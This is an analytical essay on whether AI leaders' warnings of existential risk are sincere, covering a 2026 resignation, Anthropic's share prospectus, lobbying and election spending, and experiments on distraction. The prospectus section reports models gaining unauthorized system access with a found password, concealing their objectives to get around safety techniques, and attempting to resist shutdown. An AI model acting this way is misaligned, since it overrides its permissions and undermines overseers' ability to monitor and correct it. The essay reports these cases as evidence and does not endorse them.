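On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Five days later, his first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached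 6 million.

Coxon's assurance that this was "not a marketing stunt" is another denial he could have made whether or not it was true. Skeptics also had some grounds for suspicion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces posts in which he predicts "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", which could pass for advertising. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. So he had planned the announcement. But people who resign with a message often brief a newspaper first, and he could have planned the announcement and still meant what he said.

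Coxon's finances are better evidence of his sincerity. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. If he were insincere, he could have waited until November, especially with a share offering on the way. He did still hold equity in OpenAI, so he would benefit if alarm raises the value of every AI company. But accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and proposing a ban on improving its products would be an odd way to promote it.

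His resignation is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had been there four months by his own account, and his job was not in safety. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared that it would.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His "we" supports Coxon's claim about what people inside the company think, so it is more relevant here than his estimate of more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also work at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this was a time for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said the companies should slow down.

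paddo borrows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term for this, a preference cascade, in which people say what they have long thought once they see others saying it. That is plausible. But Coxon's first post also collected 790,000 likes, and an employee who thought he was talking nonsense had little reason to say so that week. The replies therefore probably overstate how widely the staff agree. Hubinger's is the hardest to explain away, because he admitted that his employer had no plan for aligning a superintelligence a few weeks before it asked the public to buy its shares.

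### Amodei's response and what it cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has warned of AI's risks even when this led people to accuse it of hype. He calls for a slower pace, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined his call. On September 13, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

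In paddo's view, Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his remedy, so agreeing with him "cost nothing and changed nothing." That was a little harsh even then, since Amodei also committed Anthropic in the essay to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. On November 30, he added that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

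Some people who share the fear were scathing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. The restraint is also weak evidence of sacrifice. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not mind it.

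Critics often say that nobody who believed AI could cause a catastrophe would keep building it. The objection applies to Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that the risk depends on how developers behave, so a careful company at the front can lower it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that companies can make the risk small without many years of slowdown and an international agreement, and he wants AI research paused as soon as possible.

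Amodei's answer is coherent. It is also very convenient for the head of an AI company, and outsiders can't check it, because he has not said what would persuade him to stop. If he is deceiving anyone, including himself, he is more likely to be doing so about this justification than about his fear.

The most expensive thing Anthropic has done on principle was to refuse to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a security risk. Anthropic has told investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases as a result. This shows that its leaders will give up money for some of the things they say they believe, though the dispute was not about extinction.

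### Statements from before there was a product

Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and ended it by urging people to prepare for such machines to avert disaster. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Asked how likely human extinction was within roughly a year of human-level AI, he guessed 5 percent, or maybe 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. His co-founder Demis Hassabis left less evidence of his views. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to agree to an ethics board, whose members Google never publicly named. They probably would not have bargained for a board if they had no worries.

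Sam Altman has called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In June 2015 he said that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime there would be great companies. The remark sounds like a joke, but he was helping to start OpenAI at the time.

Amodei points to research on AI's risks that he took part in from 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The paper he links to is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to finish sooner. The paper shows an early interest in safety, but it is little evidence that he expected anything like extinction at the time.

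None of these men had a chatbot to sell, so their early statements are better evidence of sincere belief than the recent ones. But they still had a motive to warn about AI, because they needed investors, donors and researchers, and some of the likeliest candidates were people who already feared it.

The same problem affects the private messages that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He was saying the same in public, so the email gives no sign that he was bluffing. But he was writing to a billionaire who was known to fear AI and whose help he wanted. Musk accuses Altman in the complaint of exploiting that fear to win his support, and if he is right, the email is no better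 evidence of what Altman believed than a public speech would be.

An email of September 2017 is more convincing because sending it put OpenAI's funding at risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and his colleague Greg Brockman while the founders were arguing over who would run a new for-profit company. He told Musk, then OpenAI's most important donor, that the proposed structure could give him absolute control of human-level AI, and that they had founded OpenAI to avoid such a dictatorship. Musk answered that he had had enough. In this email Sutskever feared a person with too much power, rather than a machine. He also asked Altman whether building AI was truly his main motivation, so one of Altman's closest colleagues doubted his motives years before ChatGPT was released.

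### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence that the company believes its warnings than it first appears, because the threat of lawsuits mostly discourages companies from hiding dangers, not from exaggerating them. US law lets investors sue over material facts that a company misstates or leaves out, but hardly anyone sues because a company overstated a danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600.

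Lawyers' caution does not fully explain the warnings in Anthropic's filing. Every company that goes public has cautious lawyers, but according to Mills, no other in modern history had gone so far in warning of existential risk. The State of AI had predicted that the filing would describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability, since securities law assumes that the worst outcome is a financial loss. Anthropic largely did so, and Ortutay quotes passages that end by saying a disaster could "adversely affect our business". But Anthropic also stated plainly that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and added that people "within our organization" share the concern.

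Three weeks after Hubinger's post, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described a draft filing that included the warning. After that post, leaving the warning out might have been riskier than putting it in. The filing is therefore fair evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this fear, which Hubinger had already shown, but weak evidence about what any particular executive believes.

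Anthropic's reports of specific events are stronger evidence, because an invented incident would be a false statement of fact. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

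Critics can still call this a sales pitch, and Ortutay writes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". A sales motive explains a warning that AI is powerful, but it explains less well an admission that the company may lose track of what its product is doing, or that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

### Warnings that softened

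The best evidence for insincerity is that some executives have changed what they say about the danger when it suited them. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of AI in which the only specific downside he named was disruption to jobs. By then OpenAI had more to lose from regulation, and it had just opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. He did not explain what had reduced the danger. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed.

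Each of these statements is defensible on its own. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent does not expect it to happen. But a reader of the 2024 essay would never have guessed that Altman had recently ranked the danger with nuclear war, and an honest man who still thought so would have mentioned it. Altman either changed his mind without saying why or dropped the subject because it had become awkward.

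Amodei has varied his emphasis too. In October 2024 he published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". He once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had softened this prediction and now called AI a multiplier of output. Altman had made a similar change, and both men's companies were preparing to go public. These changes concerned jobs, not extinction, but they suggest that both men adjust their message to the audience.

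However, it fits poorly with the charge that warnings are a sales technique. If alarm attracted investors, executives should have become louder as the share offerings approached. They apparently expected gloom to put people off. Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought the same much earlier. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said of AI in 2023 that it was no different from how microwaves work. Many of the people with the most to gain from AI have played down the danger. This does not settle whether OpenAI's warnings in 2015 were a sales technique, because a start-up that needs attention may have different interests from a large company that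 already has it.

The evidence of sincerity varies from person to person. Coxon and Hubinger almost certainly mean what they say. Amodei probably does too, given how long he has worked on the problem, though his reasons for building AI anyway deserve more suspicion. Altman may well have been sincere in 2015, but his public statements since then are a poor guide to what he believes.

### How much a warning proves

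*Fortune*'s *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. By saying "admit", Sanders treats the warning as a confession, which people believe because nobody confesses without a reason. Critics who call the warnings hype say the executives had a reason other than believing them. If critics could prove that the executives would have warned in any case, the warnings would not be evidence of what the executives believe.

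If the charge is true, executives benefit from warning whether or not the danger is real. Suppose they would warn with probability 0.8 in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was real before hearing the warning should still think so afterward.

If the executives are more honest, and would warn with probability only 0.4 if there were no danger, the ratio is 2. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the estimate rises from 10 percent to about 18. If a critic then proves that they would have warned anyway, the estimate returns to 10 percent. It should not fall further, because the critic has removed evidence for the danger without supplying any against it. The person's reasons for the original 10 percent, such as the argument about misalignment, still stand as they did before.

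The warnings would be evidence against the danger only if AI executives were less likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one. That claim goes well beyond the charge of hype. One could argue for it by pointing to the cigarette companies, which hid a real danger. If executives would speak up with probability 0.4 about a real danger and 0.8 about an imaginary one, their warnings would halve the odds of danger, and the 10 percent probability would fall to about 5 percent. But Coxon's report that executives are more fearful in private is some evidence that a real danger would not make them quieter.

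### Why sincerity is not enough

Even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, they could still be wrong. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting for the claim that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. If so, the people who know most about AI may also be among the most likely to overestimate its dangers.

Companies also select for believers. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly is more likely to work elsewhere, and one who finds it unbearable may leave, as Coxon did. The calculation about warnings therefore applies to beliefs too. If a company that hires this way would be full of frightened people whether or not the danger was real, their fear, even if sincere,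 has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of danger.

Counting the people who are afraid can also overstate the evidence, because their warnings may not be independent. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 8, enough to raise a probability of 10 percent to 47 percent. If all three people got the idea from the same books and forums, the combined ratio may be barely more than 2.

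People who became worried after working on AI are more informative than people who entered the field because they were already worried. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he left Google in 2023 and began to warn about them. He later put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20 percent, as Doyle recounts. Employers' hiring of people who were already worried does not explain his fear, although reporters pay far more attention to a pioneer who becomes frightened than to one who stays calm.

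## What the warnings do to investment, regulation and attention to present harms

People can study the effects of the warnings without settling what anyone believes. Swoboda and colleagues gather the critics' claims about effects into what they call the Distraction Argument. In their reconstruction it has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype about AI and investment in it, (b) lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, (c) lets AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and (d) leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
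2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Swoboda and colleagues judge the claims about effects "largely unsupported" and add that the second premise fails too, because the amount of attention and money is not always fixed. Investors who put more into AI might also pay for work on its present faults. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove offensive material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort.

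One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter and campaigns on AI risk. The institute would look bad if its warnings did harm, which is a reason to check the paper's reasoning with some care. Swoboda and colleagues ran no experiment or statistical analysis of their own. They show only that critics have not established the effects, which may still exist.

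### Whether the warnings brought in money

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that warnings caused any of this growth. They prefer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors and the resulting rush to build AI frightened people.

The investment boom and the alarm both followed ChatGPT, so their timing doesn't show whether the alarm caused the boom. The boom could even have caused the alarm, since people have more to fear as companies spend more on larger models. Neither the critics nor Swoboda and colleagues look at cases in which the alarm varied but the technology did not, such as a warning that came without a new model.

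Anthropic's share offering is the most striking recent case. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. On November 19, 2026, their first day of trading, they closed at $97.17, up 17 percent, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Buyers had plenty of notice of the danger, since The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns of 'existential' AI risks in IPO filing* (2026) had carried a news agency's account of the warning on September 29, seven weeks earlier. In the prospectus, the company also disclosed that its models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and that the most capable could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

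Frank warnings did not prevent an enormous sale, which is some evidence against the idea that they would drive investors away and that no company would therefore issue them unless it had to. But it does not show that the warnings helped. Investors may have taken the danger as proof of the technology's power, as Serazio suggests, skipped the passage as lawyers' boilerplate, or counted the danger against the company and still thought the business worth the price. The sale would have succeeded in any of these cases, and nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched without the warning.

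The first-day gain does not show the warning's effect either. It measures the gap between the price Anthropic and its bankers set and what the market would pay, and bankers often leave room for a rise. Since the warning had been public for weeks, any effect was probably already part of the $83 offer price. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on an exchange when the warning became news, so there was no market price to watch that day.

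Investors might also have ignored the danger of extinction for reasons unrelated to hype. Refusing to buy Anthropic's shares would not make an investor safer, and no other investment would pay out if AI killed everyone. An investor who puts the chance of that at 10 percent could therefore reasonably pay about as much for the shares, relative to other shares, as one who puts it at zero. So investors' calm is weak evidence that they disbelieve the warning, and equally weak evidence that it attracted them. Smaller catastrophes are different, because survivors can sue and governments can intervene. Nolan lists possible nationalization, which no company would advertise, among the risks that Anthropic described to investors.

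The best support for the critics here comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He says Anthropic's leaders warn in public that recursive self-improvement could cause human extinction, but boast to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Even if he is right, the company was offering investors a lead over its competitors, which they could value without thinking about extinction.

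The warnings also led to calls to delay the company's stock offering. According to Direct Message News, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that someone should examine the dangers more closely before the stock market became entangled with them. David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering a year earlier, said the offering "must be paused" until someone investigated Coxon's claims. Neither stopped the sale, but a company that wanted only to raise money smoothly would probably not have given a Democratic senator and one of Trump's allies the same reason to demand a delay.

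### What the companies that warn have asked legislators for

Marcus and Serazio argue that the warnings enrich AI companies. Others care more about how the companies use the influence the warnings bring. The public record includes their responses to two California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it the next month. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that relies mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or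 European arrangements instead.

The main fight in Washington is over whether a federal law should override state AI laws (pre-emption). In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks", as Sunil reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). A week earlier, a House Republican and a House Democrat had proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

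Senators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about how strict to be, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). In October someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive afterward.

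In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relies on the Financial Times. Anthropic alone now outspends the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). But Google and Meta, which are older companies, still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months. Meta, which has warned much less about extinction, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

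These totals show that a company can buy plenty of access without predicting catastrophe. But they combine spending for and against safety laws, so they don't show what the companies asked for. Some of Anthropic's money may also have gone toward its dispute with the Pentagon.

### The rival political committees

Election spending is easier to interpret, because each side names its friends and enemies. In the United States, a super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, their executives and their investors gave to such committees and to groups that need not name their donors, ahead of the midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the fighting was between two networks:

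| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

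Bores is a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the largest AI developers. He lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June. The figures for his race come from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on his race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

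Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group in the second network, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Sledge says the company stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. The restriction may have little effect. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Bores. Even if that money came from other donors, a large gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it more to spend on campaigns.

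Neither side gained much from its spending. Most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Which version of the hype charge fits

Anthropic warns of catastrophe and pays for a campaign for stricter rules, which partly fits the charge that warnings serve to shut out competitors. As James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat whom Earle quotes, puts it, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and largely spare the start-ups that Andreessen and Sacks say the company wants to crush. A narrower charge is that Anthropic may hope such rules burden OpenAI and Meta more, because it already does much of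 what they require. We can't tell from its support for these laws whether it wants that advantage, fears catastrophe or both.

OpenAI's record is less flattering. Altman signed the extinction statement, and his company then opposed the most prominent bill meant to prevent a catastrophe. Its president, Greg Brockman, now helps fund a campaign against state AI laws. This fits the charge that executives warn in general terms and resist any rule that would bind them. But someone can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is badly written, or prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Brockman also gave his own money, and he may not share Altman's views.

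The spending against Bores is hard to reconcile with Calo and Kayser-Bril's view that talk of catastrophe weakens regulation. If such talk kept legislators busy with matters that cost the industry nothing, Leading the Future's donors would have had no reason to spend $8.1 million to defeat a man who had turned it into law. The super PACs wanted to punish legislators who push state rules, as Stan wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), and they evidently expected such laws to be expensive.

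AI companies and their backers spent tens of millions of dollars fighting each other over whether fear of AI catastrophe should lead to rules, so the record does not support the claim that the industry uses this fear for a common purpose. Critics who cite the record have to say which company they mean.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The claim that warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test, because researchers can show a warning to some people and compare them with others who didn't see it. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 different people through a paid survey platform: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second,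 and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

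Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They came to think this wording mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

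The table gives the average change in ratings among people who had read the extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance.

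| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
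| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing existential harm. Under the distraction hypothesis, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harm. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were slightly positive, though only one of the six is statistically convincing. Whichever headlines they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and more likely to cause it, but thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

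The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Critics would predict such a fall, since it suggests that bias and misinformation seem less important to people who have just read about the end of the world. The effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that it could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not one of 0.42, so any such effect is probably small.

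The experiments are limited evidence in the wider dispute because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. The main questions also asked for ratings, so participants could rate everything highly without having to choose. Hoes put the result more cautiously than her paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

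### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did make people choose between messages about AI. The researchers wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random. The researchers counted the picks to measure how strong each message was compared with the others.

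Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a danger with no precedent. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot.

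The method ranks messages only against each other, so the weakest could still move some people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received message lowered the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, so the result does not show that people dismiss every large danger.

The researchers work for campaign and policy groups and believe the existential danger is real. They presumably hoped their own worry would prove persuasive, which makes the result more credible. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because anger over those could create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This is nearly the reverse of the distraction charge. If they are right about the public, talk of extinction would be a poor way for a company to distract ordinary people.

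### Whether institutions are distracted

None of this settles what happens in newsrooms, foundations and legislatures. A reader can worry about two things at once, but front-page space, foundation budgets and committee hearings are limited. A legislature could spend its year on superintelligence because executives had asked it to, even if every voter cared about biased hiring software. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but think the results leave open what happens to funding, regulators and the public agenda.

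The evidence at that level consists mostly of examples, and most of them count against the charge. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. One of his reasons was that a law aimed at the largest models would overlook dangers from smaller, specialized ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits deal with warming and not with litter. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

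Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, at the height of the alarm, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. This is only one funder, and foundations take months to change their priorities, so a shift could have come later. Nobody can say how much such groups would have received without the extinction statement.

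The November 2026 elections are a larger test because they followed two months of news about Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. Voters seem to have focused on more immediate concerns. They rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline", as Stan reports. Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million on that opponent. Sledge thinks anger over data centers and jobs explains why the AI committees focused mostly on safe seats in the autumn.

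The critics' strongest argument now concerns a possible bargain in Congress more than competition for attention. Many state AI laws deal with present harms, including California's on deepfakes. The Senate draft would give the federal government power over dangerous models and also override state laws. Anthropic's position in June implied that it could accept an override in return for a rigorous law on catastrophic risk. That exchange could remove several state laws on deepfakes or discrimination, even if people cared about those harms as much as before. The size of the loss would depend on which state laws the override covered and whether Congress replaced them.

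## Whether high stakes put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger

Even if warnings of AI catastrophe have made AI companies richer and distracted some legislators, as critics say, legislators would still have to decide what to do about a danger that nobody has proved or ruled out. Many people who fear AI think this uncertainty counts in their favor. They say that with billions of lives at stake, anyone who wants to set the danger aside must first show that doing so is safe. Their argument starts from how courts and hospitals deal with mistakes.

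### Why the burden follows the cost of error

In ordinary debate, whoever makes a claim has to give reasons for it. A man who accuses his neighbor of poisoning his dog needs evidence, and the neighbor does not have to provide an alibi. This sensible rule does not decide who must give reasons first in the dispute about AI, because "AI could kill everyone" and "the world can safely ignore that" are both claims.

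Courts need a more definite rule, since a judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is poor. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, cites Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in a dispute between New Zealand and France over nuclear tests. He thought the party threatening the damage should bear the burden of proof, because it might hold most of the evidence about that damage.

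It also matters which mistake would be worse. A false positive treats an absent danger as real, and a false negative treats a real danger as absent. In a criminal trial, the corresponding mistakes are convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Suppose the first is k times as bad as the second, and let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting then has an expected harm of k(1 − p) and acquitting has one of p, so the court does better to convict only if p is above k/(k + 1). The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If k is 10, the court should convict only when guilt is at least 91 percent likely. In a lawsuit over money, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so k is 1 and the standard falls to 50 percent.

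A doctor in an emergency room faces the opposite imbalance. If she sends home a man who is having a heart attack, he may die, whereas keeping a healthy man overnight takes up a bed and disrupts his sleep. If the first mistake is a hundred times as bad as the second, she should keep anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent, even though most of the people she keeps will turn out to be fine.

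A 1 percent chance of a heart attack is enough for a doctor to order a blood test and keep her patient overnight for observation, even though she thinks he almost certainly isn't having one. A surgeon would need much stronger evidence before opening the man's chest, because a false alarm would then do serious harm. How much someone has to prove therefore depends on what they want to do to the patient.

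### Inductive risk

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists should reason about mistakes in this way too. She takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel pointed out that there are four possible outcomes, since a scientist can be right or wrong in accepting a hypothesis and right or wrong in rejecting it. We have to decide how good or bad each outcome would be before we can say how much evidence a scientist should require.

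Douglas's example is research on whether dioxins, a group of common pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers give the chemical to some laboratory animals and compare them with untreated ones. Some animals in both groups will get cancer, so the researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as an effect. If they require a large difference, they will seldom blame a harmless chemical, but they will more often clear a harmful one. Requiring only a smaller difference reverses this. With any given experiment, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

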